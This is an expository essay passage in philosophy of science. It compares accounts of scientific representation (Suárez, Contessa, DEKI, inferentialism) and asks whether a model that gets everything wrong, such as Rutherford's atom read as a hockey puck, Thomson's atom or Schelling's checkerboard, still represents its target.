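Suárez defended the account in the 2024 book *Inference and Representation*. Hudson (2024), reviewing the book, explains that it divides the rules of inference into two kinds. "Vertical" rules concern the internal workings of the vehicle, and "horizontal" rules take the user from the vehicle to the target. In the toboggan example, the laws of mechanics that give the box's speed are vertical, and the step from the box's speed to the toboggan's is horizontal. According to Hudson, Suárez does not think even successful modelling has to be factual.

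### Contessa's interpretation

Contessa agrees with Suárez that representation and accuracy are different things, but he thinks representation has a general sufficient condition. In his view, a vehicle is an epistemic representation of a target for all and only the people who interpret it in terms of that target. Loosely, people interpret a vehicle in terms of a target when they take facts about the vehicle to stand for supposed facts about the target. Contessa gives an exact definition of the most common kind of interpretation, which he calls "analytic".

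The user picks out a nonempty set of relevant objects in the vehicle, Ω<sub>V</sub>, and another in the target, Ω<sub>T</sub>. The user also picks out relevant relations on each side, counting properties as one-place relations, and relevant functions, which take one or more objects and return an object. The interpretation is analytic if the user takes the vehicle as a whole to denote the target and pairs all the relevant objects in the vehicle one to one with all those in the target, so that each object in the vehicle denotes its partner. The same goes for relations and functions, which must also have the same number of places as their partners.

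A piece of the Underground map with only two stations is enough to show how this works. Contessa's own map examples involve only objects and relations, so the function in the last row is added here.

| | On the map | In the network |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The circle marked Holborn; the tab marked Bethnal Green | Holborn station; Bethnal Green station |
| Relation | A red line connects *x* and *y* | Direct Central Line trains run between *x* and *y* |
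| Function | The other symbol that the red line reaches from *x*, or *x* itself if there is none | The other station that Central Line trains reach from *x*, or *x* itself if there is none |

Three rules of inference follow from such an interpretation:

1. If an object *v* in the vehicle denotes an object *t* in the target, the user may infer that *t* is in the target if and only if *v* is in the vehicle.
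2. If *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ denote *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ and the relation *R* denotes the relation *S*, the user may infer that *S* holds among *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ if and only if *R* holds among *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ.
3. If, in addition, *v* denotes *t* and the function *F* denotes the function *G*, the user may infer that *G*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ) = *t* if and only if *F*(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) = *v*.

Rule 1 lets the reader infer from the circle marked Holborn that the network has a Holborn station. Rule 2 lets the reader infer from the red line that direct trains run between Holborn and Bethnal Green. Rule 3 permits the inference that the Central Line leads from Holborn to Bethnal Green, since the red line leads from one symbol to the other. An inference from an analytically interpreted vehicle is valid if and only if it accords with one of these rules. This condition makes precise the notion of validity that Contessa's definitions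 of faithfulness rely on.

The rules work in both directions, so if a printer leaves out the red line, the reader may infer by Rule 2 that there are no direct trains. That conclusion is false, but the reader has followed the rules as closely as before.

A user can adopt an interpretation without believing what follows from it. Someone today might use Aristotle's model of the cosmos, with its rotating crystal spheres, to predict where a star will appear in two hours. They have to take a star in the model to stand for the real star, but they needn't take the crystal sphere that carries it to stand for anything. The usual model of a pendulum has a massless string, and a user can validly infer from it that the real string has no mass, but a knowledgeable user won't draw that conclusion. Contessa adds that users often cannot spell out their interpretation and may not know they have one.

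The definition doesn't compare the vehicle with the target, so it doesn't exclude a wholly unfaithful model. Contessa accepts this consequence even for someone who reads Rutherford's model of the atom as a model of a hockey puck on ice. It is less clear whether his rules allow a wholly unfaithful model, but that is a formal question, separate from what the definition requires. The misprinted map, for example, is wrong about the trains, but by Rule 1 a user can still correctly infer from it that both stations exist.

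### Does inference need an explanation?

Contessa's main complaint is that Suárez treats people's ability to draw inferences from a model as a brute fact, which makes it as mysterious as "soothsaying or divination". He also thinks Suárez has the order of explanation wrong. Nobody would use a sheet of glossy paper covered in coloured lines to cross London unless they already regarded it as a representation of the Underground network, so the inferences can't be what makes the map a representation. Contessa compares the inferences to Koplik spots, which appear if and only if a person has measles but don't explain why the person has it. On his account, the user's interpretation makes the map a representation and also explains the inferences.

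Suárez models his account on deflationary theories of truth, according to which calling a sentence true does little more than assert it, and true sentences share no hidden property. In the same way, he treats representational force and the capacity for inference as surface features of representation, which a philosopher can describe without reducing them to anything else. The 2024 book, as Hudson describes it, separates what constitutes representation from the means scientists use to represent, and recommends studying the means. On this approach, engineering practice would explain why a drawing supports inferences about a bridge, and that explanation wouldn't carry over to an equation in quantum mechanics.

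Contessa finds this answer ambiguous. Suárez may mean that representation has no further conditions, or that its further conditions vary from case to case. Contessa adds that the failure of two general theories, similarity and isomorphism, hardly shows that every general theory must fail, and he tries to provide one that succeeds. Suárez could reply that an interpretation is only a fuller description of the competence that his second condition already assumes. But Contessa's three rules explain which inferences are valid and why, so we learn more about the map from his account than from Suárez's.

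Hudson, following Nguyen and Frigg, also objects that people usually have some idea of what a model means before they know which inferences it supports. Astobiza (2025), in *Neural representations*, objects that Suárez leaves representational force unexplained, and suggests that from Callender and Cohen's standpoint this force is just the aboutness of the user's thoughts. Astobiza accepts that Suárez's account suits the diagrams and models that scientists make, but he opposes extending it to patterns of brain activity, because he thinks an animal can often use such a pattern only if the pattern's structure matches the animal's surroundings. None of these criticisms implies that a scientist's model must be partly faithful to represent its target.

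### DEKI

Nguyen and Frigg's own account builds on the work of Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin. Its name, DEKI, stands for denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. A model represents a target if and only if it meets four conditions:

1. The model denotes the target, and parts of the model may denote parts of the target.
2. The model, under an interpretation, exemplifies certain properties. This means that it has those properties and draws attention to them, as a tailor's swatch does with the colour and weave of a cloth but not with its size.
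3. The model comes with a key that associates these properties with properties that the target might have. The two sets may be the same or different.
4. The user ascribes at least one of the resulting properties to the target.

On the DEKI account, when a chemist dips litmus paper into a liquid, the strip denotes the liquid and exemplifies red. A key associates red with acidity, and the chemist ascribes acidity to the liquid. Contessa's interpretation can also pair red with acidity, but DEKI separates the key from the denotation and requires the user to ascribe something to the target.

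Whether a model is faithful also depends on the key used to read it. The reversed diagram of the three hens gives six false answers about who pecks whom under the observer's rule for reading arrows, but six correct answers under a key that reads each arrow the other way round.

A wholly unfaithful model can satisfy all four conditions, because the fourth requires only that the user ascribe a property to the target, whether or not the target has it. A chemist using contaminated litmus paper may call a neutral liquid acidic, but the strip still represents that liquid.

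The conditions also don't require the user to have good grounds for the ascription. Jared Millson and Mark Risjord have objected that DEKI cannot separate justified surrogative inferences from unjustified ones. Frigg and Nguyen distinguish derivational correctness, which concerns whether an inference follows the rules, from factual correctness, which concerns whether its conclusion is true. Millson and Risjord reply that this distinction doesn't help. The example of the hens may illustrate their point. Suppose two people draw the accurate diagram, one after watching the flock for a week and the other by guessing. Their diagrams, keys and conclusions are the same, and every inference is correct in both senses, but only the first person has any reason to believe the conclusions.

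The title of Frigg and Nguyen's response, *DEKI and the Mislocation of Justification* (2023), suggests that their critics are looking for justification in the wrong place. The hen example supports this response as much as it supports the objection. Both diagrams are about the flock, and the guesser's mistake is to trust a diagram without evidence. If representation and justified reliance are separate, a definition of representation doesn't have to settle when reliance is justified.

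### Thoroughgoing inferentialism

Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in *Scientific Representation: An Inferentialist-Expressivist Manifesto*, reject that separation. They first give an account of when scientists are justified in drawing a conclusion from a model, then use it to define representation. On their definition, a model scientifically represents a target if and only if scientists are justified in drawing conclusions from the model that answer questions about the target. They call the view "thoroughgoing inferentialism" because it does not assume that the model already denotes or resembles the target.

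Their main example is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra arrived at independently:

d*x*/d*t* = α*x* − β*xy*

d*y*/d*t* = δ*xy* − γ*y*

The equations have solutions in which *x* and *y* rise and fall in turn. Both quantities stay constant if *y* = α/β and *x* = γ/δ, because the gains and losses in each equation cancel. The equations are about animals only when somebody takes *x* to be the number of prey and *y* the number of predators. Then α is the growth rate of the prey, β*xy* is the rate at which predators eat them, δ*xy* is the growth of the predator population, and γ is the rate at which predators die or leave. Ecologists applied the model to lynx and rabbits in nineteenth-century Canada, where the Hudson's Bay Company's pelt records showed a ten-year cycle.

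A scientist might infer from the model's equilibrium that the real populations will be stable under certain conditions. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord list five tests that such an inference has to pass.

| Test | What it requires | In the lynx and rabbit case |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The conclusions answer questions that guide the inquiry | The model's simplifications must not distort the answers that ecologists want |
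| Characterization | Scientists have interpreted the model's elements appropriately | It must be biologically plausible to read α*x* as the growth of the rabbit population |
| Measurement | Measurement of the target has reliably supplied the model's values | Ecologists must be able to estimate the constants from the fur records |
| Derivation | The result follows from the model, as interpreted and measured | The equilibrium must follow from the equations |
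| No defeaters | Nothing blocks the step from the model's result to the conclusion about the target | No fact about the lynx or rabbits may refute or undercut the conclusion |

The tests depend on one another. If α*x* is the growth of the rabbit population, rabbits without predators would multiply forever, which no real population does. Whether this is a harmless simplification depends on what the ecologists want to know, so characterization depends on relevance. Measurement matters only when the question requires numerical values, which are not needed to conclude that some equilibrium exists.

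The second part of the view concerns what people do when they call a model a representation. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord adapt an idea about the word "true" from the philosopher Robert Brandom. Someone who says "Everything Hannah says is true" endorses all of Hannah's claims, including ones she has yet to make, without repeating any of them. Similarly, someone who says that the Lotka–Volterra model represents the lynx and rabbits endorses a body of inferences from the model and authorises others to draw them.

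Under this definition, a model represents its target poorly if it yields few undefeated conclusions that matter to the inquiry, and doesn't represent it at all if it justifies none. Some versions of the lynx model fitted so badly that the rabbit data matched the predator equation better than the prey equation.

### Do the five tests exclude a wholly wrong model?

The answer depends on what counts as a defeater. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord define defeaters as facts that refute a conclusion drawn from the model or undercut the model's support for it. On a strict reading, every false conclusion has a defeater, because whatever makes it false refutes it, even if nobody knows about it. A wholly unfaithful model then has no justified consequences, so it doesn't represent its target. On this reading, the definition requires at least one true conclusion, although it never mentions truth.

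Other passages suggest a looser reading, on which a defeater counts only if the scientists concerned could be expected to take it into account. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord describe passing the tests as a status that a scientific community achieves, for instance through peer review and wider debate. They also say that a model is a poor representation if very few of the conclusions it justifies are true, which implies that a justified conclusion can be false. They consider it a merit of their account that it doesn't appeal to sound inferences. On this reading, a model that was wrong about everything could still represent its target until somebody discovered that it was wrong.

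On both readings, a model that scientists *know* to be wholly wrong does not represent its target, because for each of its conclusions the scientists know a fact that refutes it. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord accept this result. They say that a model can fail to represent a target because every inference from it is defeated.

The hens make the differences easier to see. Suppose that the only relevant questions are the six about who pecks whom.

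| Diagram | Contessa's definition | Five tests, strict reading | Five tests, looser reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six answers right, from careful observation | Represents | Represents | Represents |
| All six right, by guesswork | Represents | Does not | Does not |
| All six wrong, but nobody could yet know | Represents | Does not | Represents |
| All six wrong, and the observer knows it | Represents | Does not | Does not |

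The view therefore falls between the two camps, though it does not require a middling degree of accuracy. It excludes the second diagram, which is right about everything, because nobody has good grounds for using it. On the looser reading, it admits the third, which gives only false answers. The relevance test also makes the view stricter than a requirement of partial faithfulness. By Contessa's Rule 1, a reader of the last two diagrams can soundly infer that the three hens exist, which makes both diagrams partly faithful. But that inference fails the relevance test, because nobody was asking whether the hens exist.

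The results for the last two diagrams are hard to accept. Suppose again that the observer draws an accurate diagram on Monday and the hens reverse their pecking order overnight. On the strict reading, the diagram stops representing the flock during the night, without anyone noticing. On the looser reading, it stops when the observer visits the hens on Tuesday and sees the new order. But the observer would then naturally say that the diagram is wrong about these hens, which requires that it still be about them.

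Khalifa, Millson and Risjord can reply that anyone who calls the diagram a representation endorses inferences from it, which the observer is no longer willing to do. This is a plausible account of what scientists often convey when they recommend a model. It is less plausible for someone who says that Thomson's model represented the atom as a sphere of evenly spread positive charge, since that person endorses no such conclusion. It is also unclear why a diagram that supports one right conclusion about the flock could count as a bad representation of it, while a diagram that supports none isn't a representation of it at all. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord acknowledge that this line is not sharp.

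### The smuggling objection

A common objection to definitions based on inference is that they tacitly rely on the relations they are meant to do without. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord call this the "smuggling objection" and credit it to Frigg and Nguyen, who raised it in 2020 against earlier inferentialists. Suárez is vulnerable to it because he gives only necessary conditions. The condition needed to make them sufficient might be a long disjunction, such as "is similar to the target, or is isomorphic to it, or …". Every representation would then involve at least one of the listed relations, even though no single relation would define representation.

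Khalifa, Millson and Risjord face the objection in a different form. To pass the characterization test, ecologists must read *x* as the rabbit population, which looks like taking *x* to denote the rabbits. The three authors reply that labelling a variable connects a model to language, not to the animals. Words such as "rabbit" do refer to things in the world, but every account of scientific representation assumes this. They also explain denotation in terms of inference. Someone who says that *x* denotes the rabbit population is endorsing certain inferences from what the model shows about *x* to conclusions about the rabbits.

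The reply isn't fully convincing. If "rabbit population" refers to the rabbits and the ecologists use *x* as a label for the rabbit population, it is hard to see what more they would have to do to make *x* stand for the rabbits. Contessa would call this an interpretation. But whether the definition requires faithfulness depends on which relation it tacitly assumes. If that relation is only denotation, no conclusion has to be true. A tacit requirement of likeness would require some accuracy, but the labelling of variables gives no sign of one. The pressure towards accuracy in this account comes from its explicit test for defeaters.

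### Chakravartty's reconciliation

Chakravartty denies that anyone has to choose between likeness and use. He thinks that philosophers have confused means with ends. What he calls informational views explain what scientific representations are, considered as things that carry knowledge, while functional views explain what people do when they represent something. In his comparison, one can describe the shape of a substance's molecules or say that it dissolves in water, and the two descriptions don't compete.

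But he also defends likeness as a necessary condition, arguing, like Poznic, that successful inference without it would be "a miracle". Even a model that scientists use only for its predictions must have some values close to those of its target. He thinks that what an equation on a blackboard expresses can be similar to a particle's behaviour, even if the equation looks nothing like the particle.

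Like Poznic's version, this argument concerns only successful inferences, and a wholly unfaithful model yields none. It therefore supports likeness as a condition for sound inference, but not for valid inference. Suárez and Contessa can accept likeness as a condition for sound inference. Chakravartty anticipates this point. He says that if philosophers distinguish mere representation from accurate representation, informational theories become theories of accurate representation, and "nothing is lost".

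He thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether to draw that distinction, because "scientific representation" is a technical term that philosophers may define to suit their purposes. Each choice has a drawback. If a model must reach some level of accuracy to be a representation, then a very bad representation is not a representation at all, which sounds wrong. If an intention to represent is enough, then a model of the ether counts as a representation even though the ether does not exist, and "representation" comes to mean little more than "model".

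The second drawback, however, arises only when the target doesn't exist, and both the hens and atoms exist. A philosopher could deny that a model of the ether is a representation, because it has nothing to represent, and still say that the reversed diagram represents the flock. The ether example therefore gives no reason to reject a model of a real target for lacking any relevant similarity to it, though Chakravartty expects many people to be tempted to do so.

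## Cases in which a model gets everything wrong

Contessa's definition and the five tests of Khalifa, Millson and Risjord give different results for models that scientists know to be wholly wrong. Judgements about particular cases may help in choosing between the definition and the tests.

A judgement about whether such a model represents its target is good evidence only if it is based on the right feature of the case. Someone who denies that the model represents its target may be reacting to its falsehood, but equally to its uselessness or to the thought that nobody would seriously propose it. Contessa calls epistemic representation a primarily technical notion, though he means it to capture one ordinary sense of the word. A judgement about a case can't refute a technical definition, but it can show that people don't use "represent" in that sense, or that the definition groups together things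 that scientists need to keep apart.

### Rutherford's atom as a model of a hockey puck

In Ernest Rutherford's 1911 model of the atom, electrons orbit a small, positively charged nucleus. Contessa imagines a user who takes this model to represent a hockey puck sliding on a frozen pond. The electron stands for the puck and the nucleus for the surface of the ice. The user can validly infer that the puck has a negative charge, the ice has a positive one, and the puck moves around the ice in a circular orbit. Contessa assumes that every conclusion is false, although his own rules of inference would also let the user conclude that the puck exists, which is true.

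By Contessa's definition, the model represents the puck because the user has interpreted it in terms of the puck. A critic might find this absurd and conclude that representation requires more than interpretation. Contessa considers three things the critic could be objecting to.

The critic may think the model fails to represent the puck because all its conclusions are false. Contessa replies with another invented case, in which a scientist proposes a model in good faith and investigators gradually find that it misrepresents every aspect of the system. He thinks these failures would never make us stop regarding it as a representation of that system. If he is right, falsehood alone can't explain why the puck model seems not to represent the puck, since the scientist's model is just as false.

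A defender of partial faithfulness can reject this verdict, but the consequence is odd. Suppose the hypothesis yields a hundred conclusions and experimenters refute them one by one. If a model needs at least one true conclusion to represent its target, then whoever refutes the hundredth also discovers that the hypothesis was never about the system. None of the hundred experiments would then have refuted a model of the system.

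The critic could object instead that the user *knows* the conclusions to be false. Contessa points out that this makes representation depend on what each user knows. A sufficiently ignorant user might believe a few of the conclusions, and the model would then represent the puck for that user. The failed hypothesis is also a problem for this objection, because Contessa sees no reason to think that scientists stop regarding the model as a representation when they find that even the last few inferences are unsound. At most, they stop regarding it as partly faithful. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord would disagree, so on this point the two sides judge the same case differently.

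A third possible complaint is that nobody could sincerely believe any of the model's conclusions. Requiring that somebody could believe at least one is a weaker demand, because a model that is wrong about everything could meet it if somebody once believed part of it. Contessa answers that scientists sometimes propose a model as pure conjecture, to give themselves hypotheses to investigate, without anyone believing that its conclusions will turn out to be true. He thinks this often happens when people know little or nothing about a system's internal constitution, as with atoms in the mid-nineteenth century. In *Representation and Artefactualism*, Sartori (2026) describes a milder form, in which scientists attribute much of what is true in a model to its target only as a hypothesis.

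The critic could weaken the requirement further and say that a model represents a target only if somebody has at some time thought that at least one of its conclusions might be true. People who propose a conjecture usually think it might be true, even if they don't believe it, but no sensible person thinks that a puck might orbit the ice. The weaker requirement therefore rules out the puck case but not the conjecture, and Contessa's reply doesn't address it. However, it concerns what people have thought about the model, so it doesn't support the view that some conclusion has to be *true*.

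Contessa challenges anyone still unconvinced to name the "secret ingredient" that the failed hypothesis has and the puck model lacks. His intuition is that there isn't one. The failed hypothesis may have guided research and led to better models, whereas we will learn nothing new about the puck from Rutherford's model, and classical mechanics already has simpler and better models of it. He considers this a difference in the models' circumstances. A map of a disused railway still represents the railway even if nobody is interested in it.

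A small change to the example supports him. Suppose the nucleus stands for a post in the ice, and somebody ties the puck to the post with a cord and sets it going around without telling the user. One of the user's conclusions, that the puck moves in a circle around the post, is now true. If the model had failed to represent the puck only because it wasn't partly faithful, tying the cord would have made it a representation of the puck. It seems more natural to say that the user was wrong about the puck before and is now right about one thing by luck.

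### Aiming to be faithful

Bolinska (2013), in *Epistemic representation, informativeness and the aim of faithful representation*, defines an epistemic representation as a tool for gaining information about its target system. The vehicle must be informative, meaning that it can provide specific information about the target. She argues that it can do so only if its user aims to represent the target faithfully, and she supports this with an analogy to ordinary interpretation. The analogy is natural, since we expect someone interpreting a poem to be trying to understand it, and wouldn't call it interpretation if they assigned meanings to its words at random.

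Bolinska therefore requires that the user aim to represent the target faithfully and that the vehicle be fit for that aim. Neither condition, as she states it, requires the user to succeed. The conditions could still require some truth, depending on what "information" means. Some philosophers hold that false information isn't information, and on that usage a vehicle that yielded only falsehoods would not be informative. Her reference list includes Andrea Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini's "Information without truth", whose title suggests a more permissive usage that allows information to be false.

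Bolinska's *Successful Visual Epistemic Representation* also distinguishes informativeness from accuracy. It compares the sentences "Smith lives in Canada" and "Smith lives in Toronto". The second is more informative, but if Smith lives in Mississauga, a suburb of Toronto, the first is more accurate. A vehicle can thus be informative by being specific, even where it is wrong. Bolinska requires accuracy only for *successful* representation, and only as much as the user's purpose demands. In her version of Suárez's example of pens that stand for ships, a captain telling a friend about a near collision has to show that one ship veered to the right in time, but doesn't have to show the angle accurately.

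The aim of faithfulness deals with some but not all of the hard cases. In each row of this table, every conclusion is false.

| Case | Does the user believe any conclusion? | Does the user aim to be faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Puck model, as a philosopher's exercise | No | No |
| Puck model, used by someone hoping to learn about pucks | Perhaps | Yes |
| Serious hypothesis, before any tests | Yes | Yes |
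| Pure conjecture, before any tests | No | Yes |
| Serious hypothesis, after every test has gone against it | No | Not any more |

Requiring an aim instead of a belief avoids wrongly excluding the conjecture. It also explains why the philosopher's puck seems like a cheat, since the philosopher isn't trying to find out anything about the puck. But a sincere and badly confused user is trying to find something out. If "the puck has a negative charge" counts as specific information, the model meets both of Bolinska's conditions for that user. Her proposal distinguishes between uses of the puck model but doesn't show that the model itself is unfit to represent pucks.

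The last row is harder for Bolinska to accommodate. Physics teachers still explain discarded models of the atom, but their aim isn't to represent atoms faithfully. If only the present user's aim matters, these models are no longer epistemic representations for the teachers, a result Contessa finds implausible. Bolinska could avoid this result by counting the aim of the people who proposed the models.

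The philosopher Ruyant distinguishes two senses of representation, which could help here. In one sense, representation is something a user does with a vehicle in a particular context. In the other, it is an essentially normative status that relates a community of inquirers to a kind of structure and a kind of target. The puck model may represent the puck in the first sense, for its one user, but no community has ever treated it as a model of pucks, whereas physicists adopted Thomson's model as a model of atoms. This status is a better candidate than belief or aim for what separates the two models, because it could presumably outlast both. A model can also have the status and be totally false, unless the community's norms require withdrawing it from any model that proves wrong.

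Some philosophers want evaluation to play a larger part in accounts of representation. Poznic (2018), in *Thin versus thick accounts of scientific representation*, contrasts "thin" accounts, which consider only what makes something a representation, with "thick" ones, which start from what makes a representation adequate. He defends a thick account by appealing to the epistemic aims of modelling and its normativity as a practice. Both considerations are plausible, but neither obviously prevents a model that gets everything wrong from representing its target. Similarly, we understand what an argument is partly by knowing what a good one is like, but we still count terrible ones as arguments.

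### What Thomson's atom got right

The failed hypothesis in Contessa's reply is invented, but he suggests that Thomson's model of the atom comes very close to being a real example. The model spreads the atom's mass and positive charge evenly, with the electrons embedded in the charge. In 1909 Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden sent positively charged alpha particles through gold foil 0.00004 centimetres thick. By Contessa's account, they found that about 1 particle in 20,000 scattered at an average angle of 90 degrees.

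Thomson's atom couldn't do this to an alpha particle. A rough calculation shows why. Ignoring the electrons, the largest angle through which one evenly charged sphere can turn a fast alpha particle is approximately

θ ≈ 2*Ze*² / (4πε₀*RE*),

where θ is in radians, *Ze* is the sphere's positive charge, *R* is its radius, *E* is the particle's kinetic energy and ε₀ is the electric constant. The formula compares the energy of electric repulsion at the sphere's surface with the particle's energy of motion. Gold has *Z* = 79 and an atomic radius of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. For a particle with 5 million electronvolts of energy, the angle is about 0.0003 radians, or 0.02 degrees.

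Contessa puts the number of atoms in the particle's path at roughly 400. If all of them pushed it the same way, it would be deflected by about 7 degrees in total, and even several times as many atoms wouldn't bring the deflection near 90 degrees. If they pushed it in random directions, the total deflection would typically be less than half a degree.

Rutherford solved this by shrinking the sphere. The angle grows as the radius falls, so if almost all the mass and all the positive charge are in a tiny nucleus, one close encounter can turn the particle sharply. Most particles miss every nucleus, and the electrons are too light to deflect them much. Contessa gives the nucleus a radius one-hundredth of the atom's, but the real nucleus is far smaller. By the formula above, a nucleus of the size Contessa gives would deflect the particle by only about 2 degrees.

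Thomson's model was therefore badly wrong about the inside of the atom. It still supports several true conclusions.

| Conclusion from Thomson's model | Is it true of atoms? |
|---|---|
| Atoms contain negatively charged electrons | Yes |
| Atoms also contain positive charge, which balances the electrons' charge | Yes |
| The positive charge fills the whole atom evenly | No |
| The atom's mass is spread evenly through it | No |
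| Most alpha particles pass through thin gold foil with little deflection | Yes |
| Practically none of them turn through a large angle | No |

These truths matter to physics, unlike the fact that a puck exists. Rutherford's model shares the first two and corrects the errors about charge, mass and scattering, but wrongly treats the atom as a small planetary system that obeys classical physics, under which an orbiting electron would radiate away its energy and fall into the nucleus. Both models are partly faithful to the atom. Nobody can measure faithfulness by counting true conclusions, so it is hard to say exactly how close Thomson's model comes to total failure, but "very close" seems too harsh.

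This weakens Thomson's atom as evidence for Contessa's position. Everyone agrees that the model represented atoms, and a defender of partial faithfulness can say that it did so because it got electrons and neutrality right. Other famous failures are weak evidence for the same reason. In 1953 Linus Pauling and Robert Corey published a model of DNA with three strands, with the phosphates in the middle and the bases on the outside. DNA normally has two strands, with the bases in the middle and the phosphates on the outside, but it is a helix with a backbone of sugars and phosphates, as Pauling and Corey supposed.

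It may be impossible to find a clear historical example of a serious model that was wrong about everything in a real target. Scientists who model something real usually build in facts they have already established, such as the neutrality of ordinary atoms, so their models will be partly faithful whether or not representation requires it. The lack of an example therefore doesn't support the requirement, since models can all share a feature that isn't part of what makes them represent. The historical evidence is compatible with both views, so the argument has to rest on invented cases, where intuitions are less secure.

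### Models of things that don't exist

Models of the ether and phlogiston may seem to be historical examples of models that get everything wrong, because neither exists. Physicists once thought that light travelled through an ether that filled space, and chemists once thought that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston.

A model of the ether fails in a different way from Thomson's model of the atom. Experimenters could compare Thomson's model with real atoms, but there is no ether to compare a model with. Nguyen and Frigg therefore treat targetless models as a separate test for accounts of representation, in addition to the test of allowing for inaccuracy. They expect an account to help explain how these models work, but they don't insist that such models represent in the same sense as models of real things, and some accounts deny that they represent at all. Another of their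 examples is a model of a population with four sexes. A biologist can study such a model while knowing that no such population exists, so a model can lack a target without anyone having made a mistake.

The DEKI account adopts a distinction from the philosopher Nelson Goodman that helps to describe these cases. As Sartori explains it, a representation *of* something stands in a relation to that thing, whereas a model can be a representation of a certain kind without being related to anything. A picture of a dragon belongs to the kind "dragon picture" although there are no dragons. Likewise, a model of the ether can be an ether-representation without being a representation of anything, in which case it has no degree of faithfulness, not even zero.

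How we describe a model depends on which target its user chooses. Chemists also used the phlogiston theory to reason about combustion, which does exist. They could correctly conclude from it that burning charcoal and rusting iron are the same general kind of process, though they wrongly thought that both release phlogiston. Augustin Fresnel used ideas about the ether to work out how much light glass reflects at different angles, and his formulas are still in use. These models are partly faithful if they are taken to represent combustion and light, but they have no real target if they are taken to represent phlogiston and the ether. Neither choice gives an example of a model that represents a real target and gets it completely wrong.

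### Schelling's checkerboard

Some models are so unlike their targets that it is unclear how anyone learns from them, though few people regard them as failures. Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of racial segregation is a standard example. It uses a checkerboard with some empty squares and two kinds of counter, which stand for households from two racial groups. A household stays if at least a certain share of its neighbours belong to its own group. Otherwise it moves to an empty square.

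Say the required share is one third. A household with eight neighbours, only two of them from its own group, will move. Each of those two then has one fewer neighbour from its own group, so either may move too. As moves set off further moves, the board tends to settle into large areas occupied by a single group. Yet every household would have stayed in a neighbourhood where its own group was a minority of at least one third.

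In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan lists ways in which this board differs from every real city. On the board, moving costs nothing, people can move to any empty space, there is no institutional racism, and people move because of a single preference. A user who transferred these features directly to a real city would reach a false conclusion each time. Sullivan asks how a model so unlike a city could represent one in any meaningful sense, and how it could help anyone understand why real cities are segregated.

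One answer, which Sullivan takes from James Nguyen, is that users should apply a key to the model's features instead of transferring them directly. The key turns what is inevitable on the board into a susceptibility in the city, and a specific fact about the board into a less specific claim about the city. Users then conclude that a city whose residents have a weak preference about their neighbours' race is susceptible to segregation. This may well be true, and it doesn't imply that moving house is free. With this key, the model isn't a plausible example of one that gets everything wrong.

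Careless use of keys, however, would make the question of faithfulness trivial. After the fact, somebody could choose a key on which "negatively charged" means "made of rubber", and Rutherford's atom would then yield a true claim about the hockey puck. To judge whether Schelling's model is faithful, one has to fix the key before looking at the results, or at least have a reason for it apart from the wish to be right. There is such a reason in this case. The model leaves out most of what matters in a city, so a result that is inevitable in the model can't reasonably support more than a claim about a tendency.

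According to Sullivan, interpretive views like Nguyen's hold that toy models represent because they license true inferences about their targets. This combines representing with representing accurately. On Contessa's definition, Schelling's board represents a city as soon as someone interprets it in terms of that city, and the key matters because it determines what the user may conclude. The puzzle about toy models is then mainly how they can be accurate and why anyone should believe what follows from them. Even Nguyen's careful conclusion about susceptibility needs evidence from real cities.

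Other philosophers make a more modest claim. They read Schelling's model as a "how-possibly" explanation, which shows how segregation could arise but not why it did arise anywhere. Sullivan reports that they usually read it this way because the model doesn't belong to a larger, well-confirmed theory. To learn why an actual city is segregated, researchers have to connect the model to the city by other means, for instance by finding out what residents prefer and what stops them from moving.

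### Learning without representing

On the artefactual view, the model may not even have to represent a city. Knuuttila (2011) observes in *Modelling and representing* that philosophers have assumed that models give us knowledge because they represent real targets, but have disagreed widely about how they represent them. She treats models as tools that people make and use to learn. In a more recent review, which Sartori quotes, she describes such approaches as loosening "the representational bind". Schelling's board fits her description of models as tools, because people can learn from it by changing the required share or the number of empty squares and watching what happens to the pattern.

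Some of this learning requires no target. On the board, two groups separate even though their members only weakly prefer their own kind. That is a counterexample to what many people would guess, that separation requires a strong preference, and it would be one even if there were no cities. But a user who draws a conclusion about Detroit has to take the counters to stand for people in Detroit, which by Contessa's definition makes the board an epistemic representation of Detroit. So the artefactual view seems right about general lessons like this one, but less convincing about what we can learn from the board about a particular place.

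Defenders of representation can accept much of this. Frigg and Nguyen (2017) say they don't assume that all models represent, or that representing is the only or even the main function of models. Sartori, who defends a version of DEKI, argues that some of the artefactualists' criticisms apply only to less plausible notions of representation, but he takes others seriously and changes the account to meet them. As he understands representationalism, representing isn't necessary for every success with models and doesn't guarantee success. Accuracy is a goal of representation, not a requirement. This fits Bolinska's emphasis on the user's aim, and it means that a completely inaccurate model can still represent its target.

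Artefactualism therefore doesn't support the view that a model must be partly faithful to represent its target. If we can learn something from Schelling's board even though it doesn't represent a city, then representation is less important than philosophers supposed, but not necessarily harder to achieve.

### Machine-learning models of phenomena

Sullivan argues that machine-learning models raise the same puzzle when scientists use them to study the world. Her main example is a neural network from 2017 that classifies photographs of moles and reportedly identifies melanoma better than dermatologists. Each photograph is resized to 299 by 299 pixels, and the network processes it as a grid of numbers that stand for colours. Michael Tamir and Elay Shech have suggested that this loss of similarity can make such models worse at representing phenomena. Their suggestion leads easily to what Sullivan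 calls the "ML representation hypothesis", the view that complex or opaque models fail to give us understanding because they aren't similar to their targets and so don't represent them.

Sullivan rejects the hypothesis. She admits that these networks are complex, whereas toy models are simple, but she finds idealisations at every stage of building and using the networks. For example, the simplest kind of network treats its input variables as causally independent, even where researchers know they affect one another. She compares the resized photographs with a colour-inverted picture of Barack Obama, an example from Nguyen. The inverted picture looks less like Obama than an ordinary photograph, but a viewer who knows how to reverse the colours can draw the same conclusions from it. Similarly, a user who knows how the network's numbers relate to the original photograph can still draw conclusions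 about the mole.

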